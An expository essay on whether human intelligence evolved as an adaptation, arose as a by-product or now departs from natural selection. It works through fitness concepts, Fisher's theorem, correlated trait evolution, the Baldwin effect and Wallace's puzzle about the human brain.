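# Is Intelligence an Adaptation, a By-product or a Departure from Evolution?

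## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Intelligence is the capacity to learn, to reason and to solve new problems. Many animals have some of it, human beings have an unusual amount, and biologists have argued since Darwin's day over how it came about. One answer is that natural selection favoured intelligence because it helped animals leave more offspring. Another is that intelligence was a by-product of something else that selection favoured. A third is that intelligence may have begun to work against the process that produced it, because people now use it to choose their own aims, including having few children or none. Whether these answers conflict depends on what "selection", "fitness" and "adaptation" mean, and biologists have used the last two words in more than one sense.

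### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection is the process by which heritable differences that help organisms survive and breed become more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* takes an example from Charles Darwin. Wolves vary in leg length. Long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they raise more cubs, and the cubs inherit the long legs. Over many generations, long legs spread through the population. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument to three conditions: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents more than other individuals, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The second condition is easy to forget when the trait is intelligence. If an animal is clever only because of a lucky upbringing, its offspring won't inherit its cleverness, however many there are.

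The long-legged wolves have higher fitness, which means they are expected to contribute more offspring, or more gene copies, to later generations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology treat fitness as a probabilistic disposition because defining it as the number of offspring an animal actually leaves would make "the fittest leave the most offspring" true by definition, and so explain nothing. Fitness is in this way like fragility. A glass can be fragile and never break, and a wolf that dies in a rockfall before breeding may still have been the fittest in the pack.

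That expectation has no universally accepted formula. The philosopher Robert Brandon gave an example of the problem. One organism has two offspring every year, and another has one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two a year, but over two years the first line multiplies by four (2 × 2) and the second by only three (1 × 3). A simple average is not enough, because a steady output beats an erratic one with the same mean. This matters for any trait, including intelligence, that might reduce the effect of bad years without raising the number of births in good ones.

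An animal's genes also reach later generations through its relatives. Inclusive fitness, which the British biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964, counts an individual's own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, with each effect weighted by relatedness. In a species like ours, relatedness is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. A worker honeybee normally raises no young of her own, but she feeds the queen's brood, who are her sisters and brothers, and copies of her genes spread through them. A grandmother past childbearing who finds food for her grandchildren helps spread copies of her genes in much the same way.

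### Adaptations, by-products and exaptations

Biologists have defined "adaptation" in two ways. In *Exaptation*, the paper that introduced that term, Gould and Vrba (1982) traced the split to two influential writers. George Williams reserved "adaptation" for a feature that a long period of selection had built for its present role. Walter Bock applied it to any feature that helps its bearer survive and reproduce now, whatever the feature's history. Darwin's *Origin of Species* gives an example that separates the two definitions. The bones of a young mammal's skull are separated by open sutures, which let the head compress during birth. Young birds and reptiles have sutures too, though they only have to climb out of a broken egg. Darwin concluded that sutures came from the laws of growth and that mammals later took advantage of them. On his account, the mammal's sutures are an adaptation for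 birth by Bock's definition but not by Williams's.

Williams's historical sense of "adaptation" is the useful one for asking why intelligence exists. In this sense, an adaptation is a trait that spread, or that selection kept, because of its effect on fitness. The wolf's long legs, for example, are an adaptation for running down prey.

A by-product, also called a spandrel, is a trait that spread because it was tied to another trait under selection. Gould and Vrba gave the spotted hyena as an example. Females are larger than males and dominate them, and their external genitals look almost exactly like a male's. Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, noticed that hyenas inspect one another's genitals when they meet and inferred that the female organs had evolved for that ceremony. Gould and Vrba proposed instead that selection favoured large, dominant females with high levels of male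 hormones, which masculinised the genitals as a side effect. Measurements from 1979 fitted their proposal. Male and female spotted hyenas had similar hormone levels, whereas in the two other hyena species examined, females had much lower levels than males, did not dominate them and had ordinary genitals. Gould and Vrba conceded that the measurements cannot rule out the reverse order, in which selection for the genitals raised the hormones, but they objected that nobody had considered the by-product explanation.

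An exaptation is a trait now useful for something other than what it was selected for. Mammalian skull sutures, for example, are an exaptation for birth. The earlier trait may have been an adaptation for a different function or may have had no function at all. Gould and Vrba thought biologists had neglected the second possibility, and they classed most of what the human brain does today as exaptations. *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form*, from Why Evolution Is True, uses the penguin's wing as a counterexample. Selection reshaped a flying wing for swimming, which looks like ordinary adaptive evolution. The disagreement is mostly about vocabulary, since both sides accept that traits change functions. Either way, the fact that people use their intelligence to draft contracts and land aircraft is no evidence about why intelligence first spread.

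### Selection of a trait and selection for it

The philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to distinguish traits that selection favours from traits that merely accompany them. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes the toy as a stack of four platforms with holes, widest at the top and narrowest at the bottom. Balls of several sizes and colours start on the top platform. When the toy is shaken, only the smallest balls, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. There has been selection *of* green balls, because green balls reached the bottom, but selection *for* small ones, because their size let them through the holes.

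The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Every animal that does one does the other, so both traits spread together. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, distinguishes them in terms of causes. There is selection for a trait in a population exactly when having the trait causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully. A trait is an adaptation for a task when it evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because it performed that task. By this definition, the heart is an adaptation for pumping blood but not for making noise.

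In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini attacked the distinction by arguing that if two traits always occur together, a mindless process cannot distinguish them, so there is no fact about which one it selected for. Sober agrees that selection is mindless, but he replies that "selection for" describes a causal relation, which holds whether or not anything recognises it. The toy also has no mind, and it still sorts by size. An experimenter could in principle stop a heart from pumping while leaving the noise, then muffle the noise while leaving the pumping, and compare how the animals fare. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two genes that normally occur together, then the other, then both. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini themselves accepted that one can find out whether whisky or ice makes a drinker tipsy by serving each without the other,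 and it is hard to see why the same method should fail for hearts.

Luque has a different complaint, that a sieve leaves out reproduction. He replaces it with a computer animation in which each blue ball makes two copies of itself every generation and each red ball makes one. One ball of each colour grows to 243 blue and 32 red by the sixth generation, and no ball has died. There is selection for being blue, even though nothing is filtered out. Intelligence could have spread in the same way if more intelligent individuals raised more young, even if the less intelligent survived just as well.

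So intelligence might be like the size of the balls or like their colour. It might also be partly both, because a trait can affect fitness itself and also change because of selection on another trait. Direct selection is the effect of a trait on fitness with all other measured traits held fixed. A correlated response is a change in one trait caused by selection on another, through shared genes or development, and quantitative genetics has an equation for its size.

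### Why "deliberate adaptation" is a figure of speech

Biologists often describe traits in the language of design. In *Adaptation*, Lewens (2008) explains what Williams meant by it. A screwdriver is good at levering the lids off paint tins, but that is not its function, because nobody designed it for that. A tool's function depends on what its designer intended. The function of a wing or an eye also depends on its history, but that history is one of some variants outbreeding others over past generations, without anyone intending it.

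Evolution also has no foresight. A variant spreads because of its effects, or because of what it is inherited with, in the generations in which it is spreading. A benefit that will arrive ten thousand years later does not help it spread. Gould and Vrba criticized some biologists for arguing that repeated stretches of DNA exist because evolution needs spare copies of genes as raw material for the future. Spare copies may turn out to be valuable, they replied, but a future use cannot cause a present trait. Likewise, no ancestor had a slightly larger brain so that its descendants could do algebra. Each enlargement gave a net benefit at the time, accompanied something that did, or spread by chance.

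Darwin modelled natural selection on the work of animal breeders, but unlike a breeder, natural selection has no goal. Deliberate choice plays a part in evolution only where minds already exist.

### What "intelligence" covers

Researchers measure intelligence indirectly, through four different things: brain size, the number of neurons, how fast an animal learns, and how well it scores on a test.

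Brain size can be estimated from fossil skulls, but it is a poor guide to ability. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (Leadbeater and Thornton, 2025), a review of recent work, describes what one group of researchers calls the fish challenge: relative to body size, fish brains are on average ten times smaller than those of birds and mammals, yet fish manage comparable mental feats. Extra brain tissue can also serve only one purpose. *Heliconius* butterflies, which remember long routes between the plants whose pollen they eat, have greatly enlarged mushroom bodies, the centres of learning in an insect's brain. They have better long-term visual memory than related butterflies but are no better at learning smells. Two brains of equal weight can also hold very different numbers of neurons, because neurons differ in size and in how tightly they pack.

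Learning speed is measured on a particular task, and the butterflies show why the result may not carry over to another. Test scores also mix ability with circumstance. A hungry animal works harder for a food reward and may look cleverer than a well-fed one. In people, schooling and practice raise scores.

Why a species has a capacity is also a different question from why its members differ in it. The capacity for language may be a major product of selection, but nearly all human beings learn a language, so a test of whether someone can do so would hardly distinguish one person from another. Intelligence test scores measure differences between people. A finding that higher scorers have more or fewer children is therefore about variation among people alive now, and it takes further argument to draw conclusions from it about the origin of the human mind.

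### How all three answers can be true

Feathers show how one trait can support claims that seem to conflict. Gould and Vrba described a common scenario, without endorsing it, in which feathers first kept small dinosaurs warm, longer feathers on the forelimbs then helped them catch insects, and the feathered forelimbs later proved useful for flying. They wrote that finding a feathered running dinosaur among the ancestors of birds would show that early feathers were not adaptations for flight. Fossil hunters have since found many feathered dinosaurs, and, according to Live Science's *Exaptation*, the earliest feathers belonged to animals that could not fly. The later origin of flight is much better established than the earlier roles in insulation and insect-catching, which remain guesses.

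It still makes sense to call a swallow's wing feathers adaptations for flight. Once birds were flying, selection modified their feathers for flight and has maintained them since, because a swallow with poor feathers catches fewer insects. A feather's present effect can also differ from both the reason it first evolved and the reason selection maintained it. Egrets grow fine plumes in the breeding season and display them in courtship. In the late nineteenth century, hat-makers paid well for those plumes and hunters shot egrets at their nests to get them, so a courtship ornament increased the birds' risk of being killed.

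The answer can differ for the origin of intelligence, its later maintenance and its present effect. Larger brains might have spread at first as a by-product, because the genes behind them also affected something else. In one simulation of human ancestors that Leadbeater and Thornton report, those genes also affected fertility. Selection might then have kept larger brains as an adaptation, because their owners were better at finding food and managing allies. The same brains might now be a departure from evolution, leading people to have fewer children than they could raise.

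The adaptation and by-product answers compete when they concern the same ability over the same stretch of time, and even then the dispute is often about how much each explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* sets out three increasingly strong claims about a trait's evolution: selection played some role, selection was an important cause, or selection is a sufficient explanation and the trait is better than any available alternative. Few biologists would deny the weakest claim for human intelligence. The strongest requires much more than evidence that selection was important.

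"Departure" also needs care, because it can mean either that intelligence now lowers fitness, as the egret's plumes once did, or that intelligent creatures pursue aims other than fitness, whatever the effect on their birth rate. In a sense, animals have always done the second. They seek proxy goals, such as sweetness or status, that used to go with fitness, and they need no concept of fitness to do so. The ability to reach these goals without gaining fitness, as when contraception separates sex from pregnancy, may be new in humans. Humans are still subject to natural selection. If heritable differences in cleverness lead some people to have fewer children, selection is acting against cleverness.

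### Which evidence bears on which answer

Fossils date the growth of the brain, and comparisons between species show whether big brains go with rich diets, large groups or long lives. Both are mainly evidence about origin, and neither easily separates a cause from other factors that occur with it. If brain size and diet are correlated across species, for example, either may have influenced the other, or a third variable may have influenced both. Simulations can vary one cause at a time, which fossils do not allow, but their results are only as good as the model's assumptions. Design arguments rely on the fit between a trait's structure and a task. This fit is also evidence about history, but it can mislead, as the skull sutures show.

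Breeding experiments test whether traits are linked. If flies or fish bred for quick learning also live shorter lives or are less fertile, then learning trades off against lifespan or fertility, and selection on those traits will change learning too. Genomes carry traces of selection over past generations, so they provide evidence about the long middle period in which selection may have maintained or altered intelligence. But a gene usually affects several traits, and the trace does not show which of them selection acted on.

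The most direct evidence of intelligence's present effects on fitness is a count of survivors and offspring, taken from field studies for animals and birth records for people. Leadbeater and Thornton cite a quantitative review in which 70 per cent of studies within animal species found no effect of test performance on fitness or on traits that bear on it. Small samples, hungry subjects or drawbacks that cancel the benefits could account for some of these results. Even a solid null result would not settle how intelligence originated, since selection can build a trait over a million years and then stop acting on the differences that remain. Birth records also cannot settle two partly philosophical questions raised by the aims people pursue: whether evolved minds can steer evolution, and whether they can trust their own judgement about where they came from.

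## Theory: how far natural selection optimises

If natural selection always produced the best available design, the existence of intelligence would be good evidence that it helped animals leave more offspring. Many ecologists work on roughly that assumption. They ask which behaviour would leave an animal the most offspring and expect to find the animal doing it. Population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, mostly doubt that any such rule holds in general. *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, by the philosopher Birch, describes a theoretical rift between the two fields. Much of the argument goes back to a theorem from 1930.

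### Fisher's fundamental theorem

R. A. Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, called his result the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In words, the rate at which selection raises a population's mean fitness equals the population's genetic variance in fitness. For generations that do not overlap, the formula is:

change in mean fitness due to selection = V / W

Here W is mean fitness before selection and V is the additive genetic variance in fitness. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Fisher defined the average effect of an allele (a version of a gene) as the average change in fitness from swapping one copy of an alternative version for it, across the individuals in the population as they are. The variance is "additive" because the average effects of all the alleles an individual carries are added up, and V is the variance of those sums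 across the population. Fisher left out the effects of particular gene combinations because sexual parents pass on single genes and break the combinations up.

Suppose half of an asexual population leave one offspring each and half leave three. The mean number of offspring is 2 and the variance is 1, so selection should raise the mean by 1/2. In the next generation, a quarter of the population are of the first type and three quarters are of the second, so the mean does rise to 2.5.

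Since a variance cannot be negative, the theorem looks like a guarantee that populations improve. Sewall Wright, an American geneticist, used it in that way. He pictured evolution as movement over an "adaptive landscape" in which height stands for mean fitness and selection pushes a population up the nearest hill. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, argues that Fisher meant something narrower, which most readers missed until George Price explained it in 1972. The total change in mean fitness has two parts:

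total change = change due to selection + change due to the environment

The first part is the new generation's fitness under the old conditions minus the old generation's fitness. The second part is the difference made by the new conditions. Fisher's "environment" included the weather, predators and competitors, and also the frequencies of all the other genes in the population. He expected the second part to be usually negative and to cancel most of the gain from the first, because no population can grow or shrink for ever. The theorem covers only the first part, so it does not imply that mean fitness will rise.

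### A population that selection makes worse off

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory, shows how large the second part can be. Animals meet in random pairs, and each one either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. Each offspring has a single parent and behaves as that parent did.

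If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator averages 3x offspring and a defector averages 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. The defector therefore averages 1 + x more offspring at every value of x. Once a single defector appears by mutation, selection increases the share of defectors until hardly any cooperators remain.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
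| 100% | 3 | – | 3 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0% | – | 1 | 1 |

Selection has reduced the population's mean payoff from 3 to 1, and Fisher's theorem held throughout. In the generation with equal numbers of each type, the variance in payoff is 0.5625. Dividing this by the mean of 2.25 gives a predicted gain of 0.25. Cooperators then fall to one third of the population. At the old payoffs, the new population would average 2.5, which matches the prediction. But with fewer cooperators to exploit, both types now do worse, and the actual mean is 1.89. The theorem therefore attributes a change of +0.25 to selection and −0.61 to the environment.

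Birch objects that the "environment" got worse because selection had removed cooperators, so selection caused that loss too. Selection cannot act here without changing the genetic environment, which weakens the reply that it would raise mean fitness if that environment stayed constant. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, is more sympathetic to Fisher's method. He compares it to isolating the effect of gravity from the actual path of a falling body, and points out that machine learning also adjusts each parameter of a system as if the others were fixed. He concedes that the method can't predict how mean fitness will change. *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection* treats the theorem as essentially a proposal for defining two terms, "fitness" and "due to natural selection". That seems a fair description of the remaining disagreement, since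 nobody disputes the mathematics. The total change in mean fitness is the relevant figure for judging whether a population ended up better off.

Mean fitness can fall without any social conflict. Birch cites a 1964 model by the geneticist P. A. P. Moran in which fitness depends on two genes and selection lowers mean fitness. This can happen because an allele that does well in the gene combinations parents carry may do badly in the new combinations that sexual reproduction creates. Mutation can also undo selection's gains. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows that mean fitness is certain to rise only when mutation rates are very low.

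### Grafen's attempt to link selection to optimisation

A population of defectors in the prisoner's dilemma does badly, but each defector is doing the best it can, because against another defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. So selection might optimise individuals even where it fails to optimise populations. Birch (2017), in *Fitness Maximization*, separates four such claims and argues that none entails any of the others. Each claim concerns either the population's mean fitness or the fitness of individuals, and describes either where evolution stops or which direction it moves in.

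The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen set out to give the individual version a mathematical basis, in what he called the Formal Darwinism project. Ecologists already described animals as if they were agents trying to maximise their fitness, and Grafen wanted to show when that description was justified. He proved links between the Price equation and an optimisation programme of the kind economists use. The Price equation splits the change in any heritable quantity into a part due to its covariance with fitness and a part due to imperfect transmission. The optimisation programme consists of a set of feasible options and a quantity to maximise. One link is that if individuals achieve different values of the maximised quantity, the change in every gene's frequency equals the covariance between that gene and those values. Grafen argued that in social settings the maximised quantity is inclusive fitness.

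Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, accept Grafen's proofs of links between selection and optimality but doubt that they support what ecologists assume. Ecologists assume that a wide range of variants was available and that genetics did not block the best one. Grafen's links hold whether or not either assumption is true. They hold however small the set of feasible options is, and even in cases where selection can never make the best design universal.

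Sickle-cell disease is such a case. A person with one copy of the sickle-cell allele has some protection from malaria, while a person with two copies has the disease. Suppose, for illustration, that people with no copies have 80 per cent of the fitness of people with one, and that people with two leave no children. Selection stops changing the allele's frequency when it reaches one sixth. About 69 per cent of newborns then have no copies, 28 per cent have one and 3 per cent have two. Mean fitness is as high as random mating allows, yet most people lack the fittest combination. Selection can't make everyone a carrier, because on average only half the children of two carriers are carriers.

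Grafen called such cases exceptional. Okasha and Paternotte question his grounds for this, since interactions between genes are common. They accept that the success of research that assumes optimality may show that the problem is rare in practice, but then that success, rather than the proofs, would justify the assumption. They still think the links are useful as axioms that any satisfactory concept of fitness ought to meet.

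Given more time, selection might still reach the optimum in some of these cases. Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops, determined by the details of its genetics, before it reaches a terminus where individuals behave optimally. For instance, a new mutation might give malaria resistance without the disease. Birch replies that a population reaches the terminus only if the necessary mutations occur and the environment stays the same for long enough. He would stop looking for a universal rule and ask, for each trait, whether the conditions for optimisation held.

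Views have since converged somewhat. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept the technical difficulties that Birch describes but defend inclusive fitness as a practical framework. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, likewise call the idea that organisms appear designed to maximise their inclusive fitness an approximation, though "an incredibly useful" one. They disagree with Lutz Fromhage and colleagues, who think organisms appear designed to maximise a different quantity, which also counts the help and harm an individual receives from others.

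### Traits that change together

Selection also acts on whole organisms, whose traits share genes. In 1979 the American biologist Russell Lande published an equation for how several traits change together over one generation:

change in mean traits = G × β

The selection gradient, β, is a list of the strengths of direct selection on each trait, measured by how steeply relative fitness rises with that trait. G is a table of genetic variances and covariances. Its diagonal entries measure each trait's heritable variation, and its other entries measure how far the genetic contributions to two traits vary together.

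González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, use a simple G for two traits to illustrate the equation:

G = (1, 0.5; 0.5, 1)

Both traits have a genetic variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. Now let selection ignore the first trait and favour the second, with β = (0, 0.2):

- first trait: 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1
- second trait: 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.2

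The first trait grows half as fast as the second with no direct selection on it at all. Next, let selection oppose the first trait slightly, with β = (−0.05, 0.2):

- first trait: 1 × (−0.05) + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05
- second trait: 0.5 × (−0.05) + 1 × 0.2 = 0.175

The first trait still grows, even though having more of it lowers fitness. If the first trait were brain size and the second fertility, brains would expand as a by-product, as in the simulation González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe. Someone who saw only the fossils might well conclude that selection had favoured larger brains.

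The equation is reliable only over a few generations, because G itself evolves. Its selection gradients also depend on which traits the researcher includes. If the researcher leaves out a trait that affects fitness and is correlated with brain size, that trait's effect will look like direct selection on brain size.

### Development, chance and delay

The genetic links in the G above slow a population and change its direction, but they do not stop it. Suppose selection favours opposite changes in the two traits, with β = (−0.2, 0.2). The traits change by −0.1 and 0.1, so they separate at half the speed they would without the link. Now suppose the body develops so that any gene enlarging one trait enlarges the other by the same amount. Every entry in G is then 1, and neither trait evolves, even though the same selection still acts on both. This is a developmental constraint, a limit on which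 variants can appear because of the way bodies grow. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe it as a path across Wright's landscape. A population can move only along the path, and it stops at the path's highest point, which may be well below the nearest summit. A change in how bodies develop can therefore change where evolution ends up even if selection stays the same.

Gene frequencies also change by chance, because each generation inherits a finite sample of its parents' genes. This random change is called genetic drift, and Templeton (2010) explains in *Has Human Evolution Stopped?* that its strength is inversely proportional to population size. If an allele raises fitness by 1 per cent and makes up half the copies of its gene, selection adds about a quarter of a percentage point to its share in one generation. In a population of 50, chance typically moves the share by about five points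 in either direction, far more than selection does. In a population of 50,000, chance moves it by about 0.16 points, and over many generations these random changes partly cancel while selection's small gains add up.

Wright thought that drift could help adaptation in the long run by moving a small, isolated group away from a fairly fit combination of genes to a point from which selection could lead to a fitter one. Fisher and his colleague E. B. Ford disagreed. They had found yearly swings in gene frequency in a wild population that were too large for random sampling to explain, and they concluded that fluctuating selection could cause such swings in large populations too. Frank points out that both sides accepted that drift happens but disagreed about how much it mattered. Our ancestors often lived in small groups, so a gene's spread through them is weaker evidence that it was useful than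 the same spread through a huge population would be.

Selection is also slow. An allele with a steady 1 per cent advantage needs about 920 generations to go from 1 per cent of a population to 99 per cent. In humans that is some 23,000 years, about twice as long as people have farmed. Bodies and minds can therefore be suited to conditions that no longer exist, although it is easy to exaggerate how old those conditions must be. On the Pacific island of Nauru, about 28 per cent of adults had type 2 diabetes after mining wealth brought in refined food, though the disease had been rare a generation earlier. A popular explanation is that people carry genes suited to Stone Age famines. Templeton argues that famines within recorded history are a better explanation, partly because several of the risk alleles lie in stretches of DNA that show signs of recent selection. The idea that famine selected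 these alleles is disputed. If Templeton is right, genes still lag behind diet, but by much less time than the Stone Age explanation requires.

### How learning can steer genetic evolution

Learning lets an animal adjust within its own lifetime, and it can also change which genes selection favours. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, and it is now called the Baldwin effect. Animals that can learn a useful behaviour survive long enough to breed. Among their descendants, selection then favours genes that make the behaviour quicker to learn, until some of it needs no learning. The effect works through ordinary selection among genes, and offspring do not inherit what their parents learned.

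*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, 1987) describes a simple simulation of evolution in organisms that can learn. Each of 1,000 organisms had a brain with 20 possible connections, and one gene for each connection set it to on, set it to off or left it open to learning. Only one of the 1,048,576 on-off combinations gave any advantage, so an organism with 19 correct connections did no better than one with none. At the start, on average, half the genes were open to learning, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong.

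Each organism then had 1,000 trials to set its open connections at random, and it stopped if it found the good combination. The sooner it succeeded, the better its chance of becoming a parent, up to about 20 times the chance of an organism that never succeeded. Offspring inherited a mixture of two parents' genes, with the open ones still open.

Without learning, selection cannot favour organisms that are nearly right, because every organism except a perfect one scores the same. A perfect one that arose by chance would lose its combination of genes as soon as it mated. With learning, an organism with ten right genes and ten open ones has a one in 1,024 chance of finding the right settings on each trial, and about a 62 per cent chance of finding them within its lifetime. An organism with only five open genes needs about 32 trials on average. Organisms that are nearly right therefore score higher,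 and each further right gene raises the score a little more. In Hinton and Nowlan's terms, learning surrounds a lone spike in the landscape with a slope that selection can climb. Over the 50 generations they plotted, the right settings spread and the wrong ones almost disappeared.

Many genes stayed open, however. Hinton and Nowlan argued that an organism with only a few open connections learns them so fast that fixing them brings little benefit. Inman Harvey, in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks* (1993), attributed much of the remainder to genetic drift, which has a significant effect in a population of 1,000.

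The simulation shows that the effect can happen, but under favourable conditions. Partial solutions brought no benefit in the simulation, which is rare in real problems. Where partial solutions help, selection can improve a trait gradually without learning, and learning may slow selection down by letting animals with worse genes perform as well as animals with better ones. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms also recognised success immediately, lost nothing but time by learning, and had one gene for each connection. Their problem never changed either. If the right answer had changed every few generations, genes that fixed the old answer would have been a handicap, and selection would have favoured leaving connections to be set by learning. Changing conditions may therefore be one reason selection maintains a general ability to learn instead of replacing it with instincts.

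### In what sense selection optimises

An optimising process, in the broad sense, repeatedly keeps the variants that score higher on some measure, with or without foresight. Natural selection fits that description if the measure is how well a gene's carriers reproduce compared with carriers of the alternatives present at the time. Selection does not necessarily find the best design, because it can act only on variants that mutation and development supply, and it often cannot change one trait without changing others. Whether organisms aim at fitness is a separate dispute about behaviour.

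*The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution* reviews how the quantity that selection maximises also depends on what limits a population's growth. For example, one animal might have two offspring at age one and then die, while another has three at age two and then dies. If nothing limits growth, the early breeder's line doubles every year while the late breeder's multiplies by only about 1.7, so selection favours the early breeder. If crowding kills so many newborns that the population stays level, selection favours the late breeder, because it has more offspring in total. A long childhood spent learning delays breeding, so whether selection favours it can depend on how crowded the population is as well as on how much the young learn.

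Birch (2019), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement*, distinguishes between using fitness to predict which genes will spread and using it to judge whether organisms have improved. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs can be used to predict correctly that defection will spread, even though its spread leaves the population poorer. The two uses agree most closely when selection favours the same direction for a long time in a large population, and the trait has plenty of heritable variation and few harmful links to other traits. Under those conditions small gains can accumulate into something as intricate as an eye. *The inclusive fitness controversy* describes the assumption that a trait's genetics will not obstruct selection as a gambit, meaning that researchers adopt it before they know whether it is true. The assumption is riskier for intelligence than for most traits, because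 brains use a lot of energy, share many genes with the rest of the body and reached their present size in a single human lineage.

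## Arguments from design: is intelligence built for a job?

An eye has a lens, an iris and a retina, arranged so that light forms an image at the back. No other job would explain that arrangement, so biologists knew that eyes were for seeing long before they knew anything about the genes that build them. In an argument from design like this one, biologists use how well a trait does a job as evidence that selection favoured it for that job. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, applied this kind of argument to the human brain and concluded that selection could not have produced it.

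### Wallace's puzzle

The British naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, and their papers on it appeared together in 1858. In 1869 he ended a review article by claiming that selection could have given early humans a brain only slightly better than an ape's. Wallace (1870) set out the full argument in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*.

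Wallace and Darwin agreed that selection improves an organ only while the improvement benefits its owner, so it cannot build one far more powerful than the owner needs. Wallace then compared skulls, using a scale that put the brains of great apes at 10. He put Europeans at 32 and the peoples he called savages, many of them hunter-gatherers, at 26. Stone Age skulls seemed hardly smaller than modern ones. Yet Wallace thought that hunter-gatherers had little use for such large brains. He wrote that some tribes counted only to three or five, and that their hunting took no more forethought than a jaguar's. By his reasoning, selection should not have given them brains that could, with schooling, do geometry.

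Alfred Russel Wallace accepted that selection could explain a sense of justice, because a tribe whose members treated one another fairly would do better than a tribe of bullies. He could find no such explanation for abstract ideas of number, form or infinity, which became useful only much later. He inferred that a higher intelligence had prepared the human brain in advance, much as breeders produced the London dray-horse.

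Darwin was dismayed by the article. Before reading it, he had written to Wallace in March 1869 that he hoped Wallace had not murdered "your own and my child". On 14 April, after reading it, he wrote that he differed "grievously" from Wallace and saw no need for any additional cause. Wallace asked him to suspend judgement for a while.

Darwin answered publicly in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874) with a list of what people in the simplest societies had done. They had made weapons and traps, crossed to nearby islands by raft and canoe, and discovered fire, which made tough roots digestible and poisonous ones safe. Darwin credited these inventions to observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason, and could not see how a brain slightly better than an ape's would have been enough. He also pointed out that a hand able to chip a flint tool could, with practice, make almost anything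 a modern craftsman makes, which means that hands capable of watchmaking need not have evolved for it.

The American philosopher Chauncey Wright (1870), in *Limits of Natural Selection*, had already applied similar reasoning to the mind. He suggested that mental abilities beyond people's needs may be incidental to powers they use every day. He thought the most important of these powers was language, because even a little skill in it might take more brain power than great skill in anything else. In his view, a philosopher has much the same faculties as a hunter-gatherer but uses them more persistently and inherits a civilisation's accumulated knowledge. Wright also used an example from Wallace's own work, in which some caged birds whose natural song has little variety learn much better songs from other species. He saw this as little evidence that anyone had designed the birds for captivity.

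Wallace's notion of "need" is the weakest part of his argument. He wrote that selection takes a creature only far enough beyond its fellow creatures to survive them. But an early human's fellow creatures included other early humans, who were evolving too. Even when everyone can get enough food, selection for intelligence continues as long as slightly cleverer people raise more children than their neighbours, until the drawbacks of greater intelligence outweigh the benefits. The same difficulty affects a modern version of the puzzle in *The evolution of language by sexual selection*, which claims that human intelligence goes far beyond what life on the savannah required. How useful intelligence was there depended on other people as well as on the habitat.

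### Complexity, cost and fit

Modern adaptationists, who look first to selection to explain complex traits, ask whether a trait is complex, burdensome to the organism and well fitted to a task. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in October 1997, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that organs such as eyes have many precise parts in exact arrangements, which chance, or selection for something else, is extremely unlikely to produce. He saw signs of good design in the brain too, since it perceives depth, controls grasping, recognises people and balances competing demands in real time. Pinker concluded that natural selection should explain much of the brain.

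A useless trait can persist indefinitely if it does no harm and uses no resources, but selection tends to shrink one that uses up resources. Human brains consume a great deal of food and are vulnerable to blows, and Pinker added that their size compromises the design of the pelvis and makes childbirth dangerous. Some benefit must have outweighed these disadvantages, but it need not have come from intelligence. A disadvantageous trait can also spread because it is tied to a second trait with larger benefits, as in the earlier example of genetic linkage. The brain's disadvantages are therefore much stronger evidence against drift than against the by-product explanation.

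That leaves fit to a task, which is harder to judge for intelligence than for an eye. An engineer can specify what an eye has to do and measure how well it does it. But if the task of intelligence is "solving new problems", almost any success will count as evidence of fit. The evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby, in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, narrow the question by distinguishing two kinds of intelligence. A system has dedicated intelligence if it is well designed for a fixed set of problems that affected its ancestors' reproduction. It has improvisational intelligence if, in addition, some of its parts are designed to exploit new, local or short-lived conditions.

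Dedicated intelligence is common. A desert ant that has wandered far in search of food walks home in a straight line by combining the directions and distances of its outward journey. Male mice often kill unrelated pups, which brings the mother back into breeding condition sooner. After a male mates, a neural timer counts off the days of a typical pregnancy, and he stops killing pups shortly before his own could be born. In these cases the problem is precise, it recurred over many generations, and the solution fits it closely, so the design argument is about as strong as it is for an eye.

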